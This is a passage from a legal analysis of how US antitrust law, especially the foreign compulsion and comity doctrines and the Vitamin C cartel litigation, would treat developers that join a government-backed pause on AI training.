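A developer that wants a pause has a reason to ask its government to impose one. The main case against such a developer is *United States v. Sisal Sales* (1927). American banks had persuaded officials in Mexico to pass laws that helped them monopolize US imports of sisal, a fibre used to make rope. The Supreme Court held that the Mexican laws did not protect the banks, because the banks had brought about the monopoly by "their own deliberate acts". Wright thought that if the oil producers had procured the Venezuelan ban, this would have been evidence of a conspiracy, and *Sisal* would have applied.

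*Sisal* predates the 1961 rule that lets competitors lobby the government together. The Department of Justice also applies that rule's principle to genuine requests to foreign governments, so the federal agencies would not sue D merely for asking Beijing to order a pause. But even if D is allowed to ask for an order, the order might not excuse an agreement with A and B.

Whether the order excuses D probably depends a good deal on who made the real decision. Weis contrasted government involvement that the defendants had arranged, as in *Sisal*, with legislation that a government had conceived on its own. If Chinese officials studied the risks, rejected some of D's requests and wrote their own rule, D would have a fair argument that the order was the government's. The argument would be much weaker if the five developers wrote the agreement first and D then asked a ministry to make it compulsory.

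D's support for a pause could also count against it. Some courts require a defendant that pleads compulsion to have made every effort to comply with US law, which can include asking its own government to relax the order. The Second Circuit noted this in its 2021 judgment in a price-fixing suit against Chinese vitamin C exporters (FindLaw, *In re*). The oil producers had urged Interamerican to send someone to Venezuela to get the ban lifted. A developer that had campaigned for a pause could hardly claim to have resisted one. This requirement makes sense if the defence is meant to ensure fairness, but much less if it is meant to respect the foreign government's decision.

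### E's informal instruction

For E, which received only a private instruction, the best precedent is *Interamerican*, where the order was also oral and unpublished. Wright found it enough that the commission had made its wishes known and the producers had acted on them, and he did not require proof that "agents stood with guns at the wharves".

But the producers could prove much more than a conversation. They knew which body had given the order and what it forbade, and that body could stop them from exporting. In August 1960 it suspended one of them for breaking its sales rules. E can't point to a stated penalty. The officials may have said only that they "expect" or "hope" that E will join, which sounds more like the encouragement that did not protect the London reinsurers.

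The risk of punishment must also be real. In the vitamin C judgment published by FindLaw, the Second Circuit described the usual requirement as a significant risk of substantial sanctions. It cited *United States v. Brodie* (2001), which involved laws that Canada and Britain had passed to counter the American embargo on Cuba. Those laws were published, but the defence failed because a prosecution would have been very difficult and there was no evidence that either country had ever brought one. If a published law with little enforcement is not enough, E will struggle to rely on an unpublished instruction that mentions no penalty.

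This may be unfair to E. In a country where officials control licences and access to computing power, refusing a private request can be more dangerous than breaking a minor published rule. E could try to prove this with expert evidence, or by showing what happened to other companies that refused similar requests. E's government could also send the court a formal statement. But officials who gave the instruction privately may not want to describe it in public, and the subscribers would argue that a statement written after they sued was made to win the case. E's compulsion defence would probably fail unless E could show a specific threat or a history of punishment.

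The defence covers only commands from a government, not pressure from other companies. If A's cloud provider threatened to cut off any developer that kept training, the threat would not excuse A for joining the pause.

### A complete defence or one factor among several

Wright treated compulsion as a complete defence, so he did not need to weigh Venezuela's interests against American ones. In *Mannington Mills*, Weis also treated compulsion separately from comity. He rejected the compulsion argument, then sent the case back for the trial court to consider whether comity was a reason not to hear it.

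The Supreme Court has never squarely ruled on the foreign compulsion defence. It agreed to consider the issue in *Matsushita v. Zenith* (1986), a case about Japanese television makers, but decided the case on another ground. Some trial judges have treated compulsion as the same thing as a true conflict, in which a company cannot obey both US and foreign law. The Second Circuit separated the two in a 2021 judgment published on FindLaw. It treated compulsion as enough on its own to end a case, but only for conduct that the foreign government actually compelled under threat of severe sanctions. Whether there is a true conflict depends on what the foreign law requires on its face, whatever the penalty, and finding one is only one step towards dismissal for comity.

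D should therefore plead both compulsion and comity. The strength of America's interest in the case should not matter if D proves compulsion, but a judge deciding on comity will weigh it along with several other factors. D could lose on compulsion and still have a chance on comity if, for example, its government required it to coordinate with rivals but left it some choice about how to do so.

### Three possible orders to D

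The exact wording of the government's order is crucial because Section 1 applies to D's agreement with its rivals, not to the act of stopping training. Suppose the order carries severe penalties and concerns training inside China.

If the order only tells D to stop training for six months, D can obey it without entering an agreement with A or B. D can then comply with both Chinese and American law, and the Department of Justice does not accept foreign law as an excuse when a company can comply with both. This is probably the most important weakness in the compulsion defence for a training limit, because a government that wants its developers to pause would naturally write an order of this kind.

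The Supreme Court drew a similar distinction in *Fisher v. Berkeley* (1986), holding that landlords did not conspire with each other merely by following the same city rent ordinance. The dissenting judge in the vitamin C case relied on *Fisher* to argue that the Chinese exporters could have obeyed a government minimum price separately, without agreeing on prices. On this reasoning, if China orders D and other Chinese developers to stop and each obeys separately, there is no agreement under Section 1 to excuse. D needs a defence only because it also made an agreement with A, B, C and E.

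A simple order to stop would still help D in two ways. If the subscribers had no direct evidence of an agreement, D could use the order to explain why it stopped at the same time as its rivals, much as the oil producers did. D could also argue that its pause caused no extra loss, since it would have had to stop anyway. But the subscribers' main loss comes from A and B stopping. If D's promise helped persuade A and B to stop, D shares responsibility for that loss, and the order to stop does not excuse the promise.

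D's position is much better if the government orders it to join the agreement. The order might name the five developers, attach the text and require D to sign by a certain date or lose its licence to operate. D could not refuse without breaking Chinese law, and the government would have compelled the same conduct the subscribers complain about. The order would need to come before D joined, because a later one could not have compelled its original promise. D would also have to answer the *Sisal* objection if it had helped write the text or asked for the order.

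Even this order would protect only D, because a Chinese order to D does not stop A or B from training. A and B might point out that Wright dismissed the claims against every defendant, including Amoco, although the Venezuelan commission had instructed the producers. But the ban in that case kept Amoco from getting the oil it needed.

The government could instead order D to negotiate terms with foreign developers. This order would excuse D for attending the talks, but not necessarily for what it agreed to, because D could comply by negotiating in good faith and then refusing to sign. If the order required D to reach an agreement but left the terms to the companies, D could argue that it had to agree to something. The subscribers would reply, citing *Continental Ore*, that the computing threshold, the length of the pause and the penalties for cheating were D's own choices.

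The judges in the vitamin C case disagreed about a similar problem, according to the text published by FindLaw. The majority found a true conflict because Chinese law required exporters to coordinate their prices, even though the companies had some freedom in choosing them. The dissenting judge thought that the law required a minimum price at most, and that any agreement above it was voluntary. The dissent's approach would divide the pause agreement into compelled and voluntary parts. If the government required at least six months and the developers agreed on nine, the last three months would be voluntary. The majority's approach would help D more, but it concerned comity, and the majority itself described compulsion as narrower than comity.

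The compulsion defence therefore works best when the government leaves its developer the least choice. But the pause could be designed so that D would not need the defence. The Chinese government could publish a simple order to stop, and D could obey it without promising anything to anyone. A and B would then have a public reason to believe that D had stopped, and each could decide separately whether to pause too. They would have less assurance than a contract provides, particularly about whether D was obeying the order.

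### Training in data centres outside China

Suppose D also trains on rented computing power in Malaysia and Texas, and the Chinese order to join the agreement covers D's training anywhere in the world. The Department of Justice generally accepts the defence only if the company can carry out the compelled conduct entirely inside the territory of the government that gave the order. It does not accept the defence if the conduct occurs in the United States.

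D would probably lose on the Texas data centre. The agencies support their position with *Linseman v. World Hockey Association* (1977), in which pressure from the Canadian government did not excuse a professional league's ban on teenage players in the United States. The Malaysian data centre is harder to assess. D does not meet the agencies' general condition there, because the data centre is outside China, but the conduct is not in the United States either.

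D could argue that it obeyed the order entirely in China, because its managers there decided not to start the training run. The subscribers would say that the relevant location is where the run would have taken place. *Interamerican* doesn't resolve this, since the oil the producers refused to sell was itself in Venezuela. D has a good case on fairness grounds, because it faces the same Chinese penalty wherever the computers are. Respect for the foreign state supports D less, since China has a weaker claim to control what happens in a Malaysian data centre than in one of its own.

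D could also have a problem if the order covers less than the agreement does. If the order applies only to computers in China but D has promised its rivals to pause everywhere, its promise to pause in Malaysia and Texas is voluntary, because it could have kept training there without disobeying its government. D cannot plead compulsion for that part of the pause.

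## What did the Supreme Court decide in the Vitamin C case?

Whether D had to join the pause depends on Chinese law, and D will probably ask the Chinese government to tell the American judge what that law required. The judge must then decide how much to trust the answer. A government usually knows its own laws better than a foreign judge does, but it may also want to protect its companies from a large judgment. The leading case on this problem concerned vitamin C and took thirteen years to reach a Supreme Court ruling.

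### The exporters

Roche and BASF, two members of the vitamin cartel behind *Empagran*, also fixed the price of vitamin C in the early 1990s, together with Merck and the Japanese company Takeda. Chinese factories broke up that part of the cartel by using a cheaper fermentation process to undersell its members. Trager (2008), the first trial judge in the later case, *In Re Vitamin C Antitrust Litigation*, summarised the American buyers' account of what happened next. China had as many as 22 competing producers in 1997, but prices fell so far that only four large ones remained by the end of the decade. By 2001 those four had about 60% of the world market.

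The buyers alleged that the four companies agreed in December 2001 to restrict exports and raise prices. The American price, then about $2.50 a kilogram, rose to as much as $7 within a year and to $15 in April 2003, partly because the SARS outbreak had increased demand. American buyers began suing under Section 1 in January 2005, and the cases went to a single federal court in New York.

The companies did not deny fixing prices but said their government had required it. China's Ministry of Commerce supported them with a brief as a "friend of the court", someone who is not a party to the case but offers the judge information or argument. No Chinese government body had filed such a brief in a US court before.

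### The chamber and the chop

The ministry's explanation centred on the China Chamber of Commerce of Medicines and Health Products Importers and Exporters, which the buyers considered a trade association. The ministry replied that the chamber was nothing like an American chamber of commerce, because the ministry supervised it and had authorised it to regulate vitamin C exports. Judge Cogan, who took over the case after Trager's death, wrote in *In Re Vitamin C Antitrust Litigation* (2011) that the government had staffed such chambers with its own officials when it created them.

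Under rules issued in 1997, the ministry set one export quota for the country and another for each company. Only members of the chamber's vitamin C subcommittee could export, and a member that undercut the subcommittee's minimum price could lose its licence or part of its quota. The ministry, however, left the actual price to the subcommittee.

China joined the World Trade Organization (WTO) in December 2001 and abolished the 1997 rules the following March. It replaced them with a procedure called price verification and chop, a chop being an official seal. The new procedure began in May 2002 and had four steps:

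1. The exporters negotiated a minimum price for the industry, and the chamber reported it to customs.
2. Before shipping, an exporter sent the sales contract to the chamber.
3. The chamber compared the contract price with the minimum and, if the price was high enough, stamped the contract.
4. Customs let the goods leave only if the contract had the chamber's stamp.

The case depended largely on the first step. The ministry's notice mentioned "industry-wide negotiated prices" but did not expressly order anyone to negotiate. The ministry still told the court that negotiation was compulsory. It argued that "self-discipline" and similar terms had a special meaning in Chinese regulation, and that exporters knew they could lose the right to export if they refused.

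The 2002 change also removed much of what had made the older system look compulsory. Companies no longer had to join the subcommittee to export. The subcommittee's new charter described it as voluntary and no longer included the threat to have a disobedient member's export rights cancelled. Customs and the chamber could suspend the price checks if the members approved, and Cogan thought the members could probably suspend them on their own.

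### Evidence that the companies chose

According to records the buyers obtained, the exporters met in November 2001 and voted by show of hands to raise their price to $3 a kilogram and limit the next year's exports to 35,500 tons. The chamber wrote on its website that the exporters had carried out their agreement "without any government intervention". The ministry warned the court against taking such documents at face value, because the translated terms could mislead an American reader.

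The companies also broke their agreements freely. In June 2003 they set a floor price of $9.20 a kilogram, almost three times the official minimum they later described to the court. Within weeks all of them were quoting less, and nobody punished them. In 2004 Weisheng backed out of a plan for all four companies to stop production in June. Company employees testified that the chamber then forced Weisheng to rejoin the plan, but Cogan did not believe them. According to a report written at the time, Weisheng rejoined because its production line had broken down.

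An internal document of uncertain origin was more embarrassing. Its author admitted that coordinating prices or production was a kind of monopoly, but took comfort from the ministry's support in the lawsuit and expected the government to bear most of the responsibility even if the companies lost. The author also recommended doing many things "in a more hidden and smart way".

In 2002 the Chinese government told the WTO that it "gave up export administration" of vitamin C from 1 January of that year. This was perhaps the most awkward evidence in the case, because the companies' defence was that the government had administered vitamin C exports throughout the period that followed. The ministry never explained the contradiction to Cogan's satisfaction.

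None of this proves that the ministry misled the court. A government that has just joined the WTO has good reason to play down its export controls. In *Animal Science Products, Inc. v. Hebei Welcome Pharmaceutical Co*, Clarke (2018) considers it entirely possible that the ministry was more truthful in the lawsuit than China had been at the WTO. This concession carries some weight because Clarke, a specialist in Chinese law, had filed a brief supporting the buyers. In 2011 a WTO panel also found that Chinese rules for certain raw materials, administered through a different chamber, amounted to a requirement to coordinate export prices. Cogan did not think this helped the vitamin C companies, because nobody in the WTO dispute had denied that those minimum prices existed and the panel had not considered whether chamber membership was voluntary.

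### Two refusals and a verdict

Trager refused to dismiss the case in November 2008. He thought the ministry's brief deserved "substantial deference" but could not be conclusive when the documents contradicted it. The buyers' expert had also said that an organisation in China needs express permission to exist, so government approval alone could not show whether the companies had wanted the cartel or the government had imposed it on them.

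Three years later, with far more evidence, Cogan refused to end the case without a trial and held that Chinese law had not compelled the companies' conduct. The ministry had identified no penalty under the 2002 rules for failing to reach an agreement. Cogan also concluded that the chamber's stamp depended only on price, so the rules had not compelled the companies to agree to cut output. Those agreements, which included joint production stoppages, are the case's closest parallel to a pause on AI training.

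Cogan thought that even if the rules did require a minimum price, it only had to be high enough to avoid selling below cost and provoking foreign anti-dumping cases. The ministry's lawyer had said it "really didn't care" what profit margins the companies chose above that. Cogan was also suspicious because a government rarely has to force companies to do what makes them the most money. A developer might use this argument in its favor, since a pause takes away its chance to overtake its rivals. But the pause also stops those rivals from overtaking it, so a judge might still think it had joined willingly.

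Cogan especially criticized a statement the ministry added in 2009. It cited no specific rule, described the penalties vaguely and ignored the differences between the 1997 and 2002 systems. It looked to Cogan like "a carefully crafted and phrased litigation position".

One defendant settled for $10 million after Cogan's ruling, according to an article on vLex. In March 2013 a jury found against Hebei Welcome Pharmaceutical and its holding company, North China Pharmaceutical Group. The trebled judgment was about $147 million according to the appeal court, though Clarke gives $153 million. The trial court also permanently barred the two companies from violating the Sherman Act again.

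### The appeal court takes the ministry's word

The Second Circuit threw out the judgment in September 2016. In the opinion, published on Justia, Judge Peter Hall held that an American court is "bound to defer" when a foreign government takes part in the case and gives a reasonable, sworn account of its own law. Hall saw this as ordinary courtesy between countries, since the United States would expect the same in a foreign court. Hall thought deference mattered even more here because Chinese regulation was so unlike American regulation and the trial judges had relied on translations full of specialised terms.

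The ministry's reading of its notice was reasonable. Hall pointed out that it would be odd to make exporters observe an industry-wide negotiated price if none of them had to negotiate one. Once the court accepted that reading, there was a true conflict, because the companies could not obey both countries' laws. The court then weighed several other comity factors and ordered the trial judge to dismiss the case.

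Under this approach, most of the buyers' evidence was irrelevant, including whether the companies had asked for the rules and whether anyone enforced them. Hall compared the case to one about an American law requiring factory workers to wear safety masks, where a judge would not decide what the law required by counting the factories that ignored it. The comparison is partly fair, because people can break a law without repealing it. But the parties disagreed about what the Chinese notice meant, and how officials and companies treat an ambiguous rule can be good evidence of its meaning.

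Hall added in a footnote that Cogan's careful treatment of the evidence would have been "entirely appropriate" if the Chinese government had stayed out of the case. The ministry's decision to appear was therefore worth about $147 million to the two companies, even though it did not change the Chinese rules.

### Respectful consideration

The buyers asked the Supreme Court to review the case, *Animal Science Products v. Hebei Welcome* (2018). The Court agreed to consider only one of their three questions, whether a judge may independently review a foreign government's account of its own law. By the buyers' count, five federal appeals courts allowed this and two did not.

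The ministry warned in its brief that anything less than binding deference would be "profoundly disrespectful", and it sent a lawyer to the hearing in April 2018. Justice Elena Kagan asked which other countries followed the rule the ministry was proposing. The lawyer could not name one or show that China itself followed it.

On 14 June 2018 the Court ruled unanimously for the buyers. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg wrote that a federal court owes a foreign government's submission "respectful consideration" but does not have to accept it as conclusive. The ruling rests mainly on Rule 44.1 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. Before the rule was adopted in 1966, American courts treated foreign law as a fact, which a party had to prove with admissible evidence. Under Rule 44.1 it is a question of law, so the judge decides it and may consult any relevant source, even one that neither side has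 offered. A judge bound by the ministry's statement would have to ignore other relevant sources, such as what China had told the WTO.

Hall had seen no conflict with the rule because, in Hall's view, it governed which materials a judge could consider but not how much weight to give each one. That is a plausible reading of the text, but it leaves little point in letting a judge gather other sources if one of them is automatically decisive.

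Ginsburg gave no formula for how much weight a foreign government's statement deserves. The Court instead listed five considerations:

1. How clear and thorough the statement is, and how well the government supports it.
2. The context in which the government made the statement, and its purpose.
3. How transparent the foreign legal system is.
4. The role and authority of the official or body making the statement.
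5. Whether the statement is consistent with the government's past positions.

The second and fifth were obvious problems for the ministry. Constitutional Law Reporter's *Courts Must Give “Respectful Consideration” to Foreign Governments’ Interpretations of Own Laws* (2018) explains that the Court saw "cause for caution" when a government has contradicted itself or gives its account during litigation. Ginsburg also noted that the ministry had not met even the Second Circuit's own test, because it had filed only unsworn briefs and letters and had refused to let its officials testify.

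The Court accepted the premise of the argument about courtesy between countries, which is that the United States should treat other governments as it wants foreign courts to treat it. But the United States has not historically asked foreign courts to treat its descriptions of American law as binding, and neither of the two treaties the Court considered requires that. Clarke adds that many American courts had applied the weaker standard for years, apparently without any diplomatic trouble.

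### How the Court dealt with *Pink*

The companies' best precedent was *United States v. Pink* (1942). After the Russian Revolution, the Soviet government nationalised the country's insurance companies, one of which had a branch and assets in the United States. In 1933, as part of establishing diplomatic relations, the Soviet government assigned its claims to such assets to the US government. New York courts had to decide whether the nationalisation decree covered assets abroad. A Soviet legal authority, the People's Commissariat for Justice, declared that it did, and the Supreme Court called the declaration conclusive.

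If *Pink* had made every official statement about foreign law conclusive, the vitamin C companies should have won. Ginsburg gave two reasons why it did not. *Pink* predated Rule 44.1, and its circumstances were unusual because the US government had itself requested the Soviet declaration. Clarke goes further and argues that *Pink* was hardly about foreign law. Most of the judgment concerned whether New York could frustrate a settlement the President had negotiated with Moscow, and the Court dealt with the declaration in two sentences.

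This limit on *Pink* could matter if the US and Chinese governments negotiated a training limit and the State Department then asked Beijing to certify that Chinese law required D to take part. D could argue that its case was much closer to *Pink* than the vitamin C case was, because the US executive branch had sought the statement as part of its own diplomacy. That argument would probably give the statement more weight under the second consideration. It would be less likely to make the statement binding, because Rule 44.1 would still apply.

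### What the ruling left open

The Supreme Court sent the case back for the lower courts to reconsider, without deciding whether Chinese law had required the price-fixing. It made clear that the evidence Cogan had relied on was at least relevant, as Howe (2018) reported in *Opinion analysis*. In *Animal Science Products, Inc. v. Hebei Welcome Pharmaceutical Co. Ltd* (2021), the Second Circuit no longer treated the ministry's view as binding but dismissed the case again.

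The justices had also declined to hear the buyers' question about comity, which was whether a court may ever refuse, out of respect for another country, to hear a valid Sherman Act claim about injuries suffered entirely within the United States. American subscribers suing D would raise the same question, and the 2018 decision left it open. A ruling for the buyers could have eliminated comity abstention in most such cases, and a ruling against them would have given foreign defendants much firmer support.

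It is also unclear how much weight "respectful consideration" requires. Eichensehr (2019), in *Animal Science Products, Inc. v. Hebei Welcome Pharmaceutical Co. Ltd*, compares it to *Skidmore v. Swift* (1944), under which American courts weigh a US agency's interpretation by how well reasoned and consistent it is. Scholars have long disagreed about whether this counts as deference, since a judge would presumably accept a persuasive argument from anyone. Chief Justice John Roberts made a similar point at the hearing, observing that people who begin "with all due respect" usually go on to disagree.

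The Department of Justice generally accepts a sufficiently detailed formal statement from a foreign government, but a judge hearing a suit by private buyers can accept the same statement, give it partial weight or reject it.

### Two ministry statements about AI training

Suppose that before the example pause begins, a Chinese ministry publishes an order requiring D to sign the five developers' agreement or lose its licence. American subscribers sue, and the ministry sends the court a statement explaining the order and how it enforces such orders. Because the order is published, the judge can check the statement against its text, and this part of the Chinese legal system is fairly transparent to an outsider. The statement calls for some caution because the ministry wrote it for the lawsuit, but the order itself is older than the lawsuit. The ministry also has obvious authority to explain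 its own order. A statement from the Ministry of Commerce about another agency's order would probably deserve less weight.

D's main problem could be inconsistent statements by its own government. A government that wants credit for a pause may tell foreign diplomats that its developers joined voluntarily, or describe the pause at a summit as industry self-discipline. The subscribers would use such remarks as the vitamin C buyers used China's statement to the WTO. D would therefore want its government to describe the order to foreign governments in the same terms it later uses in court.

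D would also have a problem if the ministry's statement went further than the order. If the published order only required D to stop training, but the ministry told the court that D also had to make an agreement with A and B, the judge would face much the same difficulty as Cogan had with the notice about negotiated prices. The ministry might be right about how Chinese companies would understand the order, but it would still need evidence beyond its own word, such as earlier guidance to developers or a penalty imposed on a company that had stopped training but refused to sign an agreement.

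E's case is harder. Suppose that six months after the subscribers sue, a ministry writes to the court that its officials privately told E to join the pause and that refusing would have had serious consequences. The letter gives no date, names no official and cites no rule. It is unclear and poorly supported, and its purpose is plainly to help E win. Even under the Second Circuit's 2016 approach, a court might not have deferred to it, because Hall noted that deference may be inappropriate when a government offers no documents or reference to any law.

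The lack of transparency could help or hurt E, and the Court did not explain which way it should count. The vitamin C companies' expert, Shen Sibao, testified that in China even a telephone call can be binding, because what matters is the caller's authority. If so, a judge who looked only for published rules would misunderstand Chinese law, and the ministry might be the only body able to explain E's position. But the judge would have almost no way to test that explanation. Clarke notes that Shen's account is hard to reconcile with China's wish to be seen abroad as a country under the rule of law, so the ministry might hesitate to endorse it to help E.

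E's ministry would also be claiming both that a private instruction from an official is binding in China and that an official actually gave E such an instruction. The first claim is about foreign law, so the five considerations apply. The second is about what happened, and the subscribers could argue that the ministry must prove it like anyone else, with a witness they can cross-examine. E would be in a much better position if it had a dated letter from the officials, written before anyone sued, that set out the instruction and the penalty for refusing.

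## When will a US court dismiss a case out of respect for another country?

D may be unable to prove compulsion, perhaps because the Chinese order states no penalty or leaves D some choice over the terms of the pause. It can still ask for comity abstention, a dismissal out of respect for China's law and interests. D does not have to prove a threat, as it would for compulsion. The judge weighs China's interests against America's and can dismiss the whole claim if China's outweigh them.

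The Supreme Court has never approved such a dismissal in an antitrust case, and not every lower court accepts that judges may order one. D's chances therefore depend heavily on which court hears the case and on what the US government tells that court.

### From seven factors to ten

The doctrine developed in the Ninth Circuit's *Timberlane Lumber Co. v. Bank of America* (1976). Timberlane, an American company, alleged that Bank of America and others had conspired to monopolize Honduran lumber exports to the United States by stopping its Honduran subsidiaries from milling lumber. Judge Choy held that an effect on American commerce was not enough to justify applying the Sherman Act, and that a judge should also consider whether the United States ought to assert its authority "as a matter of international comity and fairness".

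*Prescriptive Comity* (Childress and Silberman, 2024) sets out the seven factors Choy listed for a judge to weigh. The judge considers the degree of conflict with foreign law or policy, the nationality and location of the parties, and how far either country could secure compliance. The judge also compares the effects in the United States with those elsewhere, and the conduct in the United States with the conduct abroad. The last two factors are whether the defendants meant to harm American commerce and whether they could have foreseen the harm. The trial court applied these factors and dismissed Timberlane's case in 1983.

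In *Mannington Mills* (1979), the dispute between two flooring manufacturers over foreign patents, Judge Weis expanded the list to ten:

1. How far US law conflicts with foreign law or policy.
2. The nationality of the parties.
3. How important the alleged conduct in the United States is compared with the conduct abroad.
4. Whether the plaintiff has a remedy abroad, and whether a case is already under way there.
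5. Whether the defendants intended to harm or affect American commerce, and whether the harm was foreseeable.
6. The possible effect on foreign relations.
7. Whether a ruling for the plaintiff would force a party to break one country's law.
8. Whether the court can make its order effective.
9. Whether the United States would accept a similar order from a foreign court.
10. Whether a treaty with the countries concerned has dealt with the issue.

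Weis didn't weight or rank the factors, so two careful judges can apply them to the same facts and disagree. In *Hartford Fire*, for example, the trial judge cited *Timberlane* when dismissing the claims against the London reinsurers, and the Ninth Circuit relied on the same case to reinstate them. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. had already rejected the approach in *Laker Airways v. Sabena* (1984), partly because judges have no neutral way to weigh one government's policies against another's.

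### Conduct that foreign law allows but does not require

When *Hartford Fire* reached the Supreme Court in 1993, the British government supported the reinsurers, arguing that Parliament had created a comprehensive system for regulating the London market and that they had acted consistently with it. The Court held, by five votes to four, that this was not enough to dismiss the case. Justice David Souter wrote that no conflict exists when a company subject to two countries' laws can comply with both. British law allowed the reinsurers to refuse certain American risks but did not require them to, so they could have obeyed both British law and the Sherman Act. Souter assumed, without deciding, that a court might dismiss a Sherman Act case for comity in some other situation.

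Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for the four dissenters, agreed that the Sherman Act can apply abroad but used comity to decide how far it reaches. Scalia argued that courts should presume Congress respects the limits international law places on each country's authority, and so should not read a statute to cover foreign conduct when that would be unreasonable. The reinsurers were British companies acting mainly in Britain under close British regulation, and Scalia found it "unimaginable" that anyone would consider it reasonable to apply American law to them. Under Scalia's approach, C would have a serious argument against applying the Sherman Act if its home government regulated the pause closely but did not order it. Under Souter's rule, there would be no conflict, because C could have complied with both countries' laws by refusing to join.

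Souter added that the Court did not need to address other comity considerations, and lawyers still disagree about how this affected the older factors. It could mean that only a true conflict now matters, or that a judge must find a true conflict before weighing the remaining factors. The Second Circuit treats a true conflict as a threshold in this second sense. The Ninth Circuit held in *Metro Industries v. Sammi* (1996) that the *Timberlane* factors had survived. The threshold approach is harder on defendants than the original lists were, because a defendant must prove that it could not obey both laws and can still lose when the judge weighs the other factors.

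*Empagran* (2004) cast doubt on balancing comity factors. The foreign vitamin buyers had proposed that judges weigh comity case by case when deciding which claims about foreign harm to hear, citing *Mannington Mills* as a model. The Supreme Court rejected this as "too complex to prove workable". It was interpreting how the FTAIA treats harm suffered abroad, so the remark does not formally prevent a judge from balancing the factors when American subscribers sue over harm in America. But the Court also said that using US antitrust law to redress domestic harm is reasonable and consistent with comity, even if it interferes with another country's regulation, and the American subscribers would quote that against D. The Court has since rejected similar balancing for securities and racketeering laws. Childress and Silberman conclude that comity may still have a role in antitrust cases, though it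 is unclear how it would work.

### Chinese law at face value

On 10 August 2021, three years after the Supreme Court sent the vitamin C case back, the Second Circuit dismissed it again, by two votes to one. Writing for the majority, Judge William Nardini adopted Scalia's view that comity is a way of interpreting a statute, and so held that the Sherman Act did not cover what the exporters had done. In practice, the majority still required a true conflict first and still used the *Mannington Mills* factors, in condensed form.

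This time the majority started with the Chinese regulations rather than the ministry's brief. The 2002 notice told the chambers to submit "industry-wide negotiated prices" to customs, and a few months later the vitamin C chamber made its subcommittee responsible for coordinating exports. The majority concluded that these texts, taken at face value, required the exporters to fix prices. Since price-fixing is illegal per se under US law, the companies could not have obeyed both countries.

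The majority also found support in other records. In December 2003, the US Trade Representative told Congress that China still controlled the prices of several products and services. That same year, Qiao Haili, the subcommittee's secretary general, reported to the ministry that coordination had raised vitamin C export prices and recovered losses for the country. Qiao also asked for legislation defining the chambers' legal status, so that their rules would not become a formality that "only honest fellows will follow". The majority inferred that the ministry expected Qiao to make the companies carry out a legal duty. But Qiao's request for legislation can be read at least as naturally as an admission that the rules had little legal force.

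The majority then applied the Supreme Court's five considerations to the ministry's statements and gave them limited weight. It was cautious because the ministry was helping Chinese companies avoid a large judgment, but it respected the ministry's rank and its consistent interest in the case. It did not think China had clearly contradicted itself by telling the World Trade Organization (WTO) that it had given up administering vitamin C exports. China might have meant that it had handed the task to the chamber, or might have exaggerated its reforms to the WTO.

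The ministry had also confused the 1997 rules with the looser ones of 2002. The majority said this weakened only the ministry's account of the penalties, which matter for compulsion but not for comity. It set aside much of Judge Cogan's reasoning in the same way. Patchy enforcement, weak sanctions and the exporters' own interest in high prices were "largely beside the point" because the question was what Chinese law required on its face.

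This is the most debatable step in the judgment. The Supreme Court had just told judges to consider any relevant source when interpreting foreign law, and how officials enforce an ambiguous notice is surely relevant to its meaning. The majority discussed such evidence at length, but relied on the records that supported a duty to coordinate and treated the exporters' repeated failures to agree as imperfect compliance with that duty.

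### Weighing the remaining factors

The majority found a true conflict and then considered five groups of factors. Nationality and location favoured dismissal because the defendants were Chinese and had fixed prices among themselves in China.

The majority treated enforcement and alternative remedies as roughly neutral factors. A large judgment might deter the exporters, but Chinese courts might refuse to enforce it, and China would probably keep setting minimum prices. The buyers had no related case pending abroad, but the US government could still take the matter to the WTO.

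Harm to American commerce counted against dismissal. The ministry admitted that the rules were partly meant to make the industry profitable, and the chamber had looked for a price that would not leave "profit room for western producers". The exporters could easily foresee that American buyers would pay more.

Reciprocity weighed heavily in favour of dismissal. The majority knew of no case in which the US government had required American exporters to fix prices, but reasoned that if it ever did, the government would expect a Chinese court to accept this as a defence. Washington probably would want that, but it is less certain that foreign courts would agree. Childress and Silberman observe that the European Union and Japan apply their competition laws to conduct abroad, apparently without a similar comity doctrine.

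The last consideration was foreign relations. China had protested repeatedly, and in April 2014 its embassy had sent the State Department a diplomatic note about joining the ministry's brief. The State Department never gave the court its view. Nardini acknowledged that judges are badly placed to assess diplomatic consequences and that the court was "left somewhat in the dark". The majority nevertheless held that foreign relations favoured dismissal, because China had objected and the executive branch had expressed no contrary view.

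The executive branch had commented on the case, however. In a Supreme Court brief, the Solicitor General, who represents the US government there, had criticized the Second Circuit's 2016 decision for giving too much weight to China's objections and too little to the American victims. He also suggested that compulsion might have been a better way to analyse the case. Nardini discounted the brief because it mainly concerned deference to foreign governments and did not predict how the outcome would affect foreign relations, a subject on which the State Department's Legal Adviser speaks for the executive. The distinction is defensible but thin, since the Solicitor General had filed the brief on behalf of the United States.

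The majority also noted that the Justice Department had not prosecuted the exporters, and saw this as a sign that America's interest was weaker than usual. But prosecutors decline cases for many reasons, and Congress created treble damages partly so that victims could enforce the law without waiting for the government.

### Judge Wesley's dissent

Judge Wesley would have upheld the $147 million judgment because he thought the exporters had at least two ways to obey both countries' laws. Without a true conflict, he saw no reason to weigh the other factors.

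The companies could have left the subcommittee. Its 2002 charter let members resign, and a 2003 announcement directed the chambers to treat nonmember exporters the same as members. The ministry conceded that a company no longer had to be a member in order to export. An exporter outside the subcommittee could have set its own price at or above the official minimum without any agreement with its rivals. The companies answered that, as elected members of the subcommittee's council, they could not leave in practice. Wesley found no legal obstacle to resigning and considered practical difficulties irrelevant because the only question was what Chinese law required. The majority replied that the companies, as China's only manufacturers, had a duty to negotiate whether or not they stayed. But the ministry had not argued that companies outside the subcommittee had to coordinate.

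The exporters could also have agreed only on the minimum price of $3.35 a kilogram. Wang Qi, an executive of one exporter, testified that the chamber did not care what companies charged above that minimum and that nobody outside the company had ordered a higher price. The majority answered that Chinese law also required the companies to coordinate their market prices, even if it let them choose the figure, but Wesley could find no rule requiring such coordination.

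Wesley also thought the majority had misunderstood the purpose of comity, which is to accommodate the central concerns of both countries. China said it wanted to avoid foreign anti-dumping cases, and a minimum price was enough for that. Protecting agreements to charge far more than the minimum gave China more than it needed and did nothing for American buyers.

Even if Chinese law required a minimum price, Wesley would have sent the case back so that the trial court could award damages only for what buyers paid above that minimum. The buyers' economist had already assumed a fixed minimum of $3.35 a kilogram. If a buyer paid $7 a kilogram but would have paid $3 without the cartel (the $3 is invented for illustration), Chinese law would account for 35 cents of the $4 overcharge. Wesley would let the buyer recover the other $3.65, while the majority would allow no recovery.

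The majority has a fair argument that the exporters had to negotiate a minimum price, but the dissent fits the evidence much better on prices above that minimum.

### The decision since 2021

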